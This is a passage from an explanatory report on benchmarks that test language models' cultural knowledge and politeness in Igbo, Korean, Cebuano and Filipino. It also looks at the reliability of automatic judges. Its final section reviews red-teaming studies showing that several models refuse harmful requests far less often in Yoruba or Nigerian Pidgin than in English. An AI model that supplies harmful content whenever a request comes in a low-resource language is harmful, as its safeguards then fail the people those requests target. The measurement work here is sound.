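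The questions in CAB-Igbo cover food, festivals, family, proverbs, funerals and social customs. Only 35 of them concern social customs and etiquette, so it is mostly a test of cultural knowledge.

### The same question in two formats

The researchers asked every question twice, once as a four-option multiple-choice question and once as an open question to answer in two to four sentences. They tested eight models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, under three conditions: entirely in English, with English instructions and an Igbo question, and entirely in Igbo. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy.

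| Model | All English | Igbo question | All Igbo | Points lost, all English to all Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% | 7.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.7% | 86.6% | 9.8 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 90.7% | 74.4% | 25.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.0% | 12.9% | 28.7% | 44.3 |
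| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 60.0% | 51.5% | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.1% | 52.9 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the largest drop between the all-English and all-Igbo conditions, from 99.0 to 46.1 per cent. It still scored 91.6 per cent when only the question and options were in Igbo, so most of the drop came from translating the instructions, which told the model to choose one option and reply with its letter. Llama may therefore have understood many of the questions but failed to follow the instructions. Counting its replies that contained no valid letter would help to test this.

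The paper also mentions minor phrasing issues in the Igbo instructions, but one of them looks serious. The English prompt for open questions ends with "Do not include any extra commentary." The Igbo version of that sentence begins *Echefula itinye*, which means "Don't forget to add", so it appears to request extra commentary instead of forbidding it.

GPT-OSS 20B's scores mean very little. The GPT-OSS models reason before they answer, and their reasoning often used up the 300 tokens (pieces of text) that the researchers allowed for each multiple-choice response. GPT-OSS 120B returned nothing in 29 per cent of cases and GPT-OSS 20B in 61 per cent. The researchers asked the larger model those questions again with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and it gave a valid letter every time. They could not rerun the smaller model because the provider had withdrawn it, so they counted its empty responses as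 wrong. When it answered, it was right 97 per cent of the time.

The English scores are suspiciously high. Even models with eight billion parameters scored more than 96 per cent, probably because many wrong options were easy to reject. One question concerns the proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke*, which means that people share first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A wrong option recommends strictly equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism", wording that does not sound like a proverb. Showing models the options without the question would show how often they can pick the right one from its wording alone.

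### One linguist and four scores

The researchers sampled 59 of the open questions and collected 1,416 answers, of which 1,415 were graded. The grader gave each answer four scores from zero to two, without knowing which model had written it.

| Score | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity | Completely accurate and specific to the culture | Partly accurate or superficial | Wrong, invented or blank |
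| Representational richness | Rich and nuanced | Basic or vague | No meaningful cultural content |
| Linguistic quality | Fluent and grammatical | Understandable despite errors | Largely unintelligible or in the wrong language |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Fully appropriate and aware of context | Partly appropriate | Off-topic or completely misaligned |

A single native-speaking linguist graded every answer, although the guidelines refer to annotators in the plural. The paper acknowledges having only one grader as a limitation. Without a second grader, nobody can tell how much the scores depend on the linguist's strictness, which the guidelines encouraged by saying to choose the lower score when in doubt.

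The four scores also contain less information than they seem to, because the linguist gave each answer the same mark for epistemic fidelity as for representational richness. The researchers reasonably argue that a wrong answer cannot be rich, but an answer can be right and brief. In practice, the two scores were one measure of cultural knowledge, which counts twice in the total.

Pragmatic proficiency scores overlap with the other scores almost as much. All of GPT-4o mini's answers got full marks for language, and 2.3 per cent were fully correct. If every intelligible answer earned one point for pragmatic proficiency and every fully correct one earned a second, the model would average 1.023, which is the published figure. Gemini's answers were all intelligible and 26.0 per cent were fully correct, and its average of 1.260 also matches this rule. The researchers do not describe this rule,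 but the linguist's marks follow it very closely.

The score for pragmatic proficiency therefore measures whether an answer was intelligible and correct. It shows very little about pragmatic failure in Thomas's sense, and a low score doesn't mean that a model was rude. The questions require a model to explain customs, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts, rather than to greet an elder or turn down an invitation.

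### What changed in Igbo

The researchers compared each model's answers to the same 59 questions in English and in Igbo, with the instructions in English both times. The table shows how the average scores changed. An asterisk marks a change whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Cultural knowledge | Linguistic quality | Pragmatic proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.34* | +0.02 | +0.19* |
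| GPT-4o mini | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.02 | −0.07* | −0.05 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | +0.03 | −0.24* | −0.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.05 | −0.46* | −0.25* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.10* | −1.36* | −0.75* |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | −0.02 | −2.00* | −1.00* |

The paper concludes that most models already lack cultural knowledge in English, and that switching to Igbo mainly lowers linguistic quality and pragmatic proficiency. If this linguist's grading is reliable, the first conclusion is well supported. The linguist classified 93 per cent of the English answers mainly as hallucinations, or made-up content, and only 4 per cent as correct. But the fact that scores didn't drop further in Igbo is weak evidence that language doesn't matter, because they were already so close to zero that they had almost no room to fall. The researchers make this point about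 Llama 3 8B Lite, and it applies to every model except Gemini.

The second half is too broad. Linguistic quality fell significantly in five of the eight models, but in Llama 3.3 70B the total fall was only about four points over 59 answers. Pragmatic proficiency fell significantly in only three models, the three whose language deteriorated most. Two of them largely stopped producing usable Igbo. Llama 3 8B Lite scored zero on everything in this condition, and one of its answers repeated *Onwuma Ojoo* over and over.

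The third, GPT-OSS 20B, may have lost points for blank answers. Its open answers were limited to 500 tokens, and blank ones scored zero. The paper does not report how many were blank, but its linguistic quality scores imply at most 57 of GPT-OSS 20B's 176 graded answers and at most five of GPT-OSS 120B's 177.

Unlike the other models, Gemini showed better cultural knowledge in Igbo. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.10 to 0.58, the only interval the paper prints in full. Its score rose further, to 0.78 out of 2, when the instructions were in Igbo too. Translating the taarof test's scenarios into Persian had a similar effect. Gemini may have learned some customs mainly from Igbo text. The linguist may also have graded answers in Igbo more generously, which a second grader would help to rule out.

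On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini got 87.0 per cent of the multiple-choice items right but gave fully correct explanations only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini's figures were 97.2 and 26.0 per cent. Part of this gap must come from the easy options and part from the strict grading, so it exaggerates how little the models knew. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat the high multiple-choice scores in AfriNORM as evidence that a model could explain a Yoruba custom.

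Both commercial models in CAB-Igbo are old by the standards of late 2026. *NaijaFacts* tested newer ones on official Nigerian statistics, and the language of the question also made little difference there. GPT-5.6 answered 28 per cent of questions correctly in English and 31 per cent in Igbo, and Claude Opus 5 answered 28 and 25 per cent. But *NaijaFacts* notes that an earlier study of everyday African culture found the opposite, that language was the bigger obstacle. Models may have learned more about daily life than about fertility rates, so their accuracy can fall further when the language changes.

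### How well the automatic judge agreed

The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other seven models' answers on the same four scores. They left out Gemini's own answers because models tend to favour their own writing. The table compares Gemini's scores with the linguist's on 1,238 answers. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that treats a one-point disagreement as less serious than a two-point one.

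| Score | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Exact agreement | Linguist's average | Gemini's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity | 0.11 | 0.28 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Representational richness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Linguistic quality | 0.83 | 0.89 | 91% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | 0.26 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.77 | 1.56 |

Gemini was of almost no use for grading cultural accuracy. It agreed with the linguist on 60 per cent of these answers, but the linguist gave at least 94 per cent of them zero, so a program that always gave zero would have agreed much more often. Gemini's own answers had been fully correct only about a quarter of the time, and it may have missed mistakes that it would have made itself.

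Gemini's and the linguist's scores for pragmatic proficiency had a high rank correlation but very low exact agreement. The rankings were similar because both gave low marks to unintelligible answers. Exact agreement was low because Gemini usually gave a fluent answer two points even if it was wrong, while the linguist gave it one.

The 0.83 agreement on linguistic quality is less impressive than it looks. A third of the answers were in English, and nearly all of those were fluent. Many of the Igbo answers were obvious failures, including one that consisted of the word *agha* repeated 166 times. A judge needs very little Igbo to mark down an answer like that, so the figure doesn't show whether Gemini could tell natural Igbo from stiff or slightly wrong Igbo.

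A study of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, gives reason to doubt automatic judges. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.46 with native speakers' scores for grammar and 0.33 for coherence. For the correctness of the Bashkir, the correlation was only 0.16, which could be due to chance. The judges also ranked GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a much newer Russian model that native speakers preferred.

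Researchers often skip this kind of check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers, none of which covered Igbo. Ten did not compare their judge with people or with known correct answers. Others did so only where it was easy. One, for example, built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

### A judge that was too harsh

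Automatic judges can score too low as well as too high, so a correction for Gemini's high scores, such as subtracting half a point from each, may not suit other judges. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) compared native speakers with GPT-5.2 as graders of language lessons in ten African languages, including Igbo and Yoruba. The speakers gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 on most of the four criteria. The gap was larger for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy, and smaller for coherence.

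The two studies differ in too many ways to show why the direction changed. The lessons were in English, for English speakers learning an African language, so a judge could follow most of the text without knowing much Igbo. GPT-5.2 is also newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its instructions reserved the top mark for flawless language with relevant cultural nuances such as honorifics. The human graders may also have been more lenient than the CAB-Igbo linguist.

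Another weakness of the comparison is that Belay and colleagues report average scores for 100 samples but no measure of agreement on individual answers. Two graders can have the same average score and still disagree about which lessons were good. They can also differ by ten points on average but rank every lesson identically, and only this kind of difference is easy to correct.

### Checking Korean verb endings

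In some languages, a simple program can do part of the judging. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested Korean in-car assistants, which have to speak to the driver at a fixed speech level. The test used three of the six traditional levels. The prompt named the level, and an answer passed only if every sentence used it.

Three people annotated each of 251 answers for speech level, and their majority verdict counted as correct. Eight language models then served as judges, first alone and then with a program that checks how each sentence ends.

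| Speech level | "Do" at this level | Judges alone | Judges with the rule | Answers at the right level, average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | *hae* | 0.81 | 0.91 | 87% |
| Polite | *haeyo* | 0.71 | 0.93 | 55% |
| Formal | *hamnida* | 0.56 | 0.97 | 66% |

Overall, the judges' agreement with people rose from 0.69 to 0.94. Some had been approving nearly everything. Three judges, including Claude 3 Haiku, agreed with people on 39 per cent of the formal answers, exactly the share that people had accepted. On the same answers, agreement rose from 0.48 to 1.00 for GPT-5 mini, a stronger model that the researchers kept for their final panel.

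The program works because Korean normally marks the speech level at the end of a sentence. GPT-4o mini first divides the answer into sentences. If the assistant is supposed to be formal and any sentence ends in *-yo*, the answer fails. The rule can't decide every case because some endings, such as *-da*, are on its lists for both casual and formal speech, so answers that pass still go to the language model. The 0.94 may be slightly too high, since the researchers added the rule after seeing the judges fail on the same set of answers.

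The last column shows that the assistants often mixed up the polite and formal levels, even though the prompt stated which one to use. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, kept to the formal level in 71 per cent of its answers when asked to use it, and to the polite level in 81 per cent when asked for that one. The check matters because a judge that approved everything would have missed these lapses.

Jeong and colleagues point out that the rule will not transfer to languages that mark politeness in other ways. A similar check would work for the Bangla verbs *ashben*, *ashbe* and *ashbi*, whose endings show which "you" the speaker has chosen. It would be much less reliable for Yoruba, where *ẹ* has several uses. Even in Korean, the rule only checks that the assistant used the politeness level it was given, so someone still has to decide which level suits the driver.

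### Why no ending reveals a hint

The same cars have to understand indirect requests. In one example, a driver says he is tired, wants to get home quickly and seems to be almost out of petrol. The assistant should set the route home and offer to go past a petrol station. The driver never asks for either, and he could say the same words with the same endings to a friend on the phone just to complain. They are a request here because he says them to something that controls the route.

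A program can find *-yo* without understanding the sentence, but recognising this hint requires understanding the situation. The final panel of three judges agreed with people 78 per cent of the time on whether assistants had understood such remarks, compared with 93 to 100 per cent for speech levels. People also found implicit meaning harder to judge. The three annotators disagreed on 25 of the 80 answers about it, but on only 3 of the 101 about casual speech.

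English shows the same contrast. Experts consulted for *T-FIX* (2025) found a model reliable on overt signs of politeness, such as "please" and "thank you", but less so on indirect or culturally specific ones. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an automatic judge recognised all 31 blunt remarks in a set of feedback on people's performances, but only one of the 14 indirect ones.

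The automatic judge was at an unfair disadvantage, because it was given only the words, while the people who labelled the remarks also knew the speaker's private opinion. "It was interesting" is a veiled criticism if the speaker privately rated the recital zero out of three, but it may be sincere if the rating was three. More training in English would not have given the judge that rating.

Giving the judge the missing information may work better than looking for clues in the wording. The taarof test did this by showing GPT-4 the reply that Iranians would expect. For Igbo, several native speakers could write down what each speaker in the test means and which replies they would accept. The judge would then only have to compare a reply with their notes, though people would still need to check a sample of its grades.

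## Cebuano and Filipino

Filipino, an official language of the Philippines, is a standardised form of Tagalog, and speakers of both show respect with a separate word, *po*. A program like the one that checks Korean verb endings could therefore catch some lapses in politeness in Tagalog. It would not work for Cebuano, which has no such word. *FILBENCH* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025) describes Cebuano as the second most widely spoken language in the Philippines, with over 28 million speakers in Cebu, Bohol and elsewhere.

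Cebuano and Tagalog share many words and form words in similar ways, and models are trained on little Cebuano. A model may therefore fill the gaps in its Cebuano with Tagalog, including Tagalog politeness conventions.

### *Po*, *opo* and the plural "you"

*On the Origins of Philippine Particle/Pronominal Sociolinguistic Use* (Kess, 1981) describes two ways of showing respect in Tagalog. One is the particle *po*, or the usually less formal *ho*, which normally follows the first word or phrase of the sentence. The plain word for "yes" is *oo*, which becomes *oho* with *ho* and *opo* with *po*. The other way is to address one person with the plural pronoun *kayo*, like French *vous*. The question *Pumunta na po ba kayo?* ("Did you go?") uses both.

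Speakers rarely combine *po* with the singular *ikaw*, except in prayer or sarcasm. A model that correctly used *po* but paired it with *ikaw* could therefore sound as if it were mocking the listener.

Kess found similar particles in languages spoken near Tagalog, such as Bikol and Kapampangan, but neither device in Cebuano, which uses titles instead.

| To one older person | Tagalog | Cebuano |
|---|---|---|
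| Respect particle | *po* or *ho* | none |
| "Yes" | *opo* | *oo* |
| "You" | *kayo* (plural) | *ikaw* (singular) |
| Term of address | *kuya* (man), *ate* (woman) | *manoy* (man), *manang* (woman) |

### How Cebuano speakers are polite

The simplest way to soften a Cebuano request is to add *palihug* ("please"), as in *Palihug tabangi ko* ("Please help me"). Speakers can also use particles. According to *Cebuano Grammar Notes* (Bunye and Yap, 1971), *kono* softens a command, as in *Lakaw na kono* ("Go now"). The same word marks a statement as someone else's, so the speaker seems to be passing on the order instead of giving it. *Kaha* makes a question more tentative, as in *Mahimo kaha kini?* ("Do you think this can be done?").

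Other particles make a question sharper. In *Diin gud ka gahapon?* ("Where in the world were you yesterday?"), *gud* adds the "in the world". Up to five of these particles can occur in a row, and a model that used them carelessly to make its text more natural could easily sound impatient.

Terms of address depend largely on age. A speaker calls an older man *manoy* or *noy*, an older woman *manang* or *nang*, and a very old person *lolo* ("grandfather") or *lola* ("grandmother"). A speaker calls a much younger male *dong* and a much younger female *day*. *Bay* is appropriate for a male friend of the same age but not in formal conversation, although an informal web guide, *cebu language*, allows it for any man.

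The same guide defines *dong* and *day* as terms for someone "younger or inferior" and gives *miss* as a politer form of *day*. If a customer calls a saleswoman his own age *day*, she may well feel that he is placing her below him. The guide also claims that Cebuanos use a name or title for the listener in nearly everything they say. If so, a message without one may seem cold even though nothing in it is rude.

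Honorifics don't always show respect. Pariña and Abatayo (2007), in *It's no laughing matter*, found that honorific markers in Cebuano jokes convey sarcasm and inequality, so a program that only counted honorifics would misjudge some of them.

### Tagalog habits in Cebuano

The most obvious error for a model writing Cebuano would be to add *po*. Briones, who considers *po* a foreign import, complains in *Linguistic appropriation*, a column in a Cebu newspaper, that young people there now add it when they speak Cebuano to elders, authority figures and strangers. But the column is evidence that some native speakers use it, presumably to be polite. A model's use of *po* in Cebuano might therefore seem normal to younger speakers and irritate older ones.

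Carrying over the plural pronoun is riskier because it can change the meaning. *Hain kamo?* means "Where are you?" when addressed to several people. If a model followed the pattern of Tagalog *kayo* and used it for one grandmother, she might wonder who else the question was about. This would be a pragmalinguistic failure, since respect would be appropriate but Cebuano doesn't show it with a plural pronoun.

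Omissions are harder to spot. In Tagalog, *po* can make a request respectful without any title. A model translating such a request into Cebuano should drop *po*, but may need to add *manang* or *palihug* to keep it equally polite. A respectful Cebuano request translated word for word into Tagalog would lack *po*, and an elder could find it not polite enough.

### What FilBench tests

FilBench combines 17 existing datasets in four categories. Six of the datasets include Cebuano.

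| Dataset | Items | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 | 99, with Filipino | Identifies the topic of a text |
| CebuaNER | 1,310 | Classifies names in news articles |
| Universal NER | 105, with Tagalog | Classifies names |
| Cebuano Readability Corpus | 350 | Picks the school grade that a children's text suits |
| Belebele | 1,800, with Filipino | Answers questions about a passage |
| Tatoeba | 2,876, with Tagalog | Translates Cebuano into English |

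The first five tasks are multiple-choice and the last requires output in English, so a model could get full marks for Cebuano without writing any Cebuano. None of the tasks tests register. The cultural category, where questions about manners would fit best, has no Cebuano items. Its Tagalog items are mostly about other subjects, since 14,042 of the 14,802 come from a translated set of exam questions that includes abstract algebra.

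Miranda and colleagues tested 27 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored highest, with 72.2 out of 100. It scored 89.0 on basic tasks such as classifying text, 80.1 on reading comprehension, 73.3 on cultural knowledge and 46.5 on generation, which here means translation. The best model built for Southeast Asia, SEA-LION v3 70B, scored 61.1 overall and 24.0 on generation.

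These figures combine the languages. GPT-4o's separate translation scores imply that only about 380 of the 5,844 sentences are in Cebuano, so a model could do badly in Cebuano with little effect on its generation score.

The translation scores use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the model's translation and the reference. If the series has L words, the translation m words and the reference n words, then

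ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The table gives the scores, out of 100, for translation from Cebuano into English.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 49.6 | 58.7 |
| Sailor2 20B (regional) | 13.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| SEA-LION v3 8B (regional) | 9.0 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.6 | 7.4 | 9.7 |

The scores from prompts without examples partly depend on whether a model guesses that it should translate, because the prompt only labels the Cebuano sentence "CEB" and leaves a space after "EN". When the researchers explicitly asked for a translation, GPT-4o's score rose from 33.8 to as much as 44.4. Many models also kept writing after the translation, which increases m and lowers the score.

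Some errors, however, were real misunderstandings. The Cebuano proverb *Kung naay aso, naay kayo* means "Where there is smoke, there is fire." Qwen 2.5 7B translated it as "If there is a dog, there is you." In Tagalog, *aso* means "dog" and *kayo* is the plural or respectful "you". Miranda and colleagues found similar confusion in other models. These errors concern vocabulary, but a model that reads Cebuano as Tagalog might also use Tagalog forms of respect when writing Cebuano.

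FilBench's translations from English into Filipino require a choice of register, but the scoring can penalize an appropriate choice. The reference for "What is your name?" is *Ano ang pangalan mo?*, with the familiar *mo*. A model that wrote *Ano po ang pangalan ninyo?*, the right way to ask an elder, would match three words and score 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 67 out of 100. The English doesn't show who is asking whom, so the lower score wouldn't mean the translation was worse.

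### Kalahi and Filipino manners

*KALAHI* (Montalan, Ngui and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Filipino benchmark, came closer to testing manners. Four native speakers wrote everyday situations with good and bad responses, which 17 people of varied ages and incomes then critiqued. Of the 150 prompts, 26 concern social etiquette. In one, a grandmother holds out her hand to a nine-year-old at a family reunion. The child should touch it to their own forehead, a gesture of respect called *mano*, rather than shake it.

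The researchers tested nine models with seven to nine billion parameters, most of them from 2024. They checked whether each model gave the best response a higher probability than the bad ones. The top model, SeaLLMs 3 7B, did so for 46.0 per cent of the prompts. Random guessing would score 24.3 per cent, and three native speakers who had not worked on the benchmark averaged 89.1 per cent. These speakers sometimes disagreed with the benchmark's writers. For example, two of the three rejected the expected answer that a guest at a wake could join the gambling to show solidarity with the bereaved.

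Four of the models also wrote their own answers to 60 of the prompts, 240 answers in all. Six native speakers graded the answers in two groups of three, and each group graded half. The table shows how many of each model's 60 answers at least two of the three graders judged to meet each criterion.

| Model | Sensitive and appropriate | Culturally actionable | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 59 | 45 | 59 |
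| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 34 | 39 |
| SeaLLMs 3 7B | 57 | 23 | 33 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 59 | 15 | 22 |

Of all the answers, 233 (97 per cent) counted as sensitive and appropriate. An answer only had to avoid recommending anything offensive, so this is much weaker evidence of politeness than it seems. Qwen's only failing answer suggested that the nine-year-old thank the grandmother with an expletive, which means that at least 37 of its 38 incoherent answers passed.

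Montalan and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the models' safety training works in Filipino. But they had no versions without that training for comparison, and a model that wrote harmless nonsense would have scored just as well.

The lower scores for cultural actionability don't measure rudeness either. Llama failed one item for advising a parent who was not rich to take a child with severe flu to hospital. Many Filipino families can't afford that, so the advice may be impractical, but it isn't rude.

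None of the seven grading criteria covered *po* or *kayo*, so a model could have addressed every adult in familiar forms without losing marks for it. The benchmark also reflects the customs of people from Metro Manila, so it is a poor guide to courtesy in Cebu, even setting aside the difference in language.

### A small test for Cebuano

No published study seems to have had native speakers rate how polite a model's Cebuano is, whether the model is regional or general. As with Yoruba pronouns, the existing scores support only weak guesses about politeness. A model that mistakes "fire" for "you" may well misread a polite request. But translating Cebuano into English doesn't require choosing between *manang* and *day*, so even a perfect translation wouldn't show which one a model would use. Newer models' better comprehension, if they have it, wouldn't show this either.

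A first test could have the model write a message in Cebuano asking a man to move a motorbike that is blocking a gate, and vary only who the man is.

| Listener | Address that graders might expect | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| A friend of the same age | *bay* or his name | *sir* |
| A stranger of the same age | *sir*, perhaps *bay* | *dong* |
| A stranger aged 70 | *noy* or *lolo* | *dong*, *bay*, or *kamo* for one person |

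The old man is also a stranger, so the last two cases differ only in age. In Brown and Levinson's terms, the second case adds distance and the third adds power, while the imposition stays the same. The prompt should state the listener's age and relationship to the writer without mentioning politeness. Forty messages per listener would estimate the share that graders accept to within about 15 percentage points, but the estimate would apply only to this request.

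Nine native speakers could grade the messages, three each from Cebu City, Bohol and Mindanao, with older and younger people in each group. Using several graders would avoid a weakness of the Igbo study, which had only one. Each grader would mark a message as too familiar, acceptable or too formal, and separately mark any words that aren't Cebuano. Some messages should come from native speakers, without being labeled as such, to show how often the graders accept messages written by people.

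The graders should first see the messages without the description of the listener and guess who each one is for. A model could write the same mild request with *palihug* to all three men, and the graders could accept every message. If the graders can't tell the friend's message from the old man's, the model hasn't adjusted its language to the listener.

Uses of *po* need a separate count. If the younger graders accept it and the older ones don't, the results should include both figures, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement that Briones describes.

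## Safety training in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, such as a request to invent a quotation from a real politician, and most published work on this training focuses on English. A model may carry refusal habits from English into Yoruba, much as it may carry habits from Tagalog into Cebuano. To decline a harmful request in Yoruba, the model has to understand it, recognise the harm and write a refusal that the user can read. Training in English might help with recognising the harm but do little for the other two steps.

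The strongest recent models decline most harmful requests in Yoruba, though less reliably than in English. Much of the difference comes from models misunderstanding requests or giving useless answers, which many safety scores group with refusals or harmful answers.

### Four outcomes and two scores

When testers give a model harmful requests, they usually report either the share of harmful answers or the share of refusals. A confused answer is neither, so it makes the model look safer on the first measure and less safe on the second.

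| Outcome | What the model does | If the tester counts harmful answers | If the tester counts refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper refusal | Understands the request and declines | Safe | Safe |
| Harmful answer | Supplies the harmful content | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Misunderstanding | Writes readable text about something else | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unusable answer | Writes text that makes no sense | Safe | Unsafe |

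A model with poor Yoruba can look very safe or very unsafe, depending on how safety is measured. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 harmful requests in English but only 7 per cent of them in Somali. That is a serious failure to refuse, but the refusal rate doesn't show how many of the other Somali answers were harmful and how many were nonsense.

The opposite mistake is to count every harmless answer as a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used an automated audit to check answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 70 per cent of these answers were real refusals in English, compared with 23 to 61 per cent in six other languages. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, avoids this mistake because its grading instructions assign a low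 safety score to answers that are harmless only because they are incoherent.

### Six models in three languages

For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, for a total of 1,200. The English versions allow a direct comparison with the translations. The 400 requests cover hate and abusive language, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes, with 100 each, and all of them state their harmful purpose openly.

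The six models date from 2024 and 2025. Two native speakers per language graded the answers for harm, helpfulness and comprehension, and a third person settled disagreements. The published scores come from a 30 per cent sample (120 answers per model and language), so each score has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. The averages below are calculated from those scores.

| Model | Refused: English | Refused: Yoruba | Refused: Pidgin | Harmful: English | Harmful: Yoruba | Harmful: Pidgin | Understood: Yoruba |
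|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 67% | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 1% | 37% | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 36% | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 27% | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 8% | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 4% | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Average | 36% | 10% | 30% | 26% | 19% | 31% | 40% |

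Five of the six models almost never refused in Yoruba, but harmful answers increased for only two, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In Pidgin they increased for four, so the abstract's statement that harmful answers increased for most models in the Nigerian languages is true of Pidgin but not of Yoruba. Two different models produced the refusal rates that the abstract contrasts, 69 per cent in English and 0 per cent in Yoruba. Gemini's refusal rate was 69 per cent in English and 55 per cent in Yoruba.

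In Yoruba, Qwen3 gave harmful answers to only 1 per cent of requests, the lowest rate of any model in the study, but it understood only 8 per cent and refused just 1 per cent. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87 per cent and gave harmful answers to 28 per cent. The rate of harmful answers alone can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. If a developer improved Qwen3's Yoruba without also working on its refusals, harmful answers might rise in the same way.

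Some of the other answers were unusable. Llama 3.1 8B repeated one request three times, and Aya 101 answered another with a long string of *ẹ káàbọ̀* ("welcome").

The comprehension scores are less reliable in English. GPT-4o mini scored 50 per cent for comprehension in English and 72 per cent in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. It refused 47 per cent of the English requests, and the graders probably marked many of those refusals as showing no comprehension. They must have graded Gemini's refusals differently, because it refused 69 per cent of the requests and still scored 98 per cent. The problem hardly affects the Yoruba scores of the five models that almost never refused.

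The refusal scores might also have missed indirect refusals in Yoruba that contained none of the keywords used to flag likely refusals. Graders confirmed the refusals that the keyword search had flagged. They agreed perfectly, but that shows little because they were checking the same flags.

### Stereotypes in Pidgin

The results by category combine all six models.

| Category | Refused: English | Refused: Yoruba | Refused: Pidgin | Harmful: English | Harmful: Yoruba | Harmful: Pidgin |
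|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and abusive language | 33% | 9% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| Harmful instructions | 52% | 12% | 52% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Political manipulation | 40% | 12% | 32% | 29% | 17% | 27% |
| Cultural stereotypes | 18% | 4% | 9% | 26% | 26% | 44% |

Nearly all of the overall increase in Pidgin comes from stereotypes. When given harmful instructions, the models refuse and give harmful answers at the same rates in Pidgin as in English, which suggests that this part of their safety training carried over to Pidgin.

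In English too, models refused least often in the stereotypes category, so there was less refusal behaviour to carry over. The category was also defined broadly. An answer counted as harmful if it promoted a negative or overly positive generalisation about a Nigerian group, so praise for one group's natural talent for business could count. A model trained to refuse dangerous instructions might well not refuse to give such praise.

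### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these 1,200 requests on newer models, but *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of those models on other harmful requests in seven African languages, including Yoruba. It sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", which are neither. The table shows the results for 100 requests that people had translated from an English benchmark or corrected after machine translation. GPT-4o is from 2024, and the other models are from late 2025 and 2026.

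| Model | English: refused / harmful / deflected | Yoruba: refused / harmful / deflected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 / 3 / 2 | 64 / 20 / 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 / 1 / 0 | 79 / 8 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 / 2 / 0 | 20 / 58 / 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96 / 1 / 3 | 69 / 8 / 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 / 2 / 4 | 85 / 7 / 8 |

GPT-5.2 did clearly better than GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as often in Yoruba as in English. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused nearly all requests in English but only a fifth in Yoruba, so recent models do not always refuse as often in Yoruba as in English.

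Across all 16 models and all the plain requests, refusals fell from 78 per cent in English to 63 per cent in six African languages. Harmful answers rose by only about one percentage point, while deflections rose by 14. Akinode and colleagues conclude that comprehension is the main obstacle. That is probably right on average, but confusion can't explain every deflection. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22 per cent of the English requests, which it is unlikely to have misunderstood. The label may also cover indirect refusals and harmless partial answers.

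GPT-4.1 assigned these labels, but it was not very accurate in Yoruba. Three native speakers labelled answers to 50 of the requests, and GPT-4.1 matched their majority verdict 61 per cent of the time. The speakers labelled 52 per cent of GPT-5.2's Yoruba answers as refusals, compared with 8 per cent of GPT-4o's, which still supports the finding that newer models are better.

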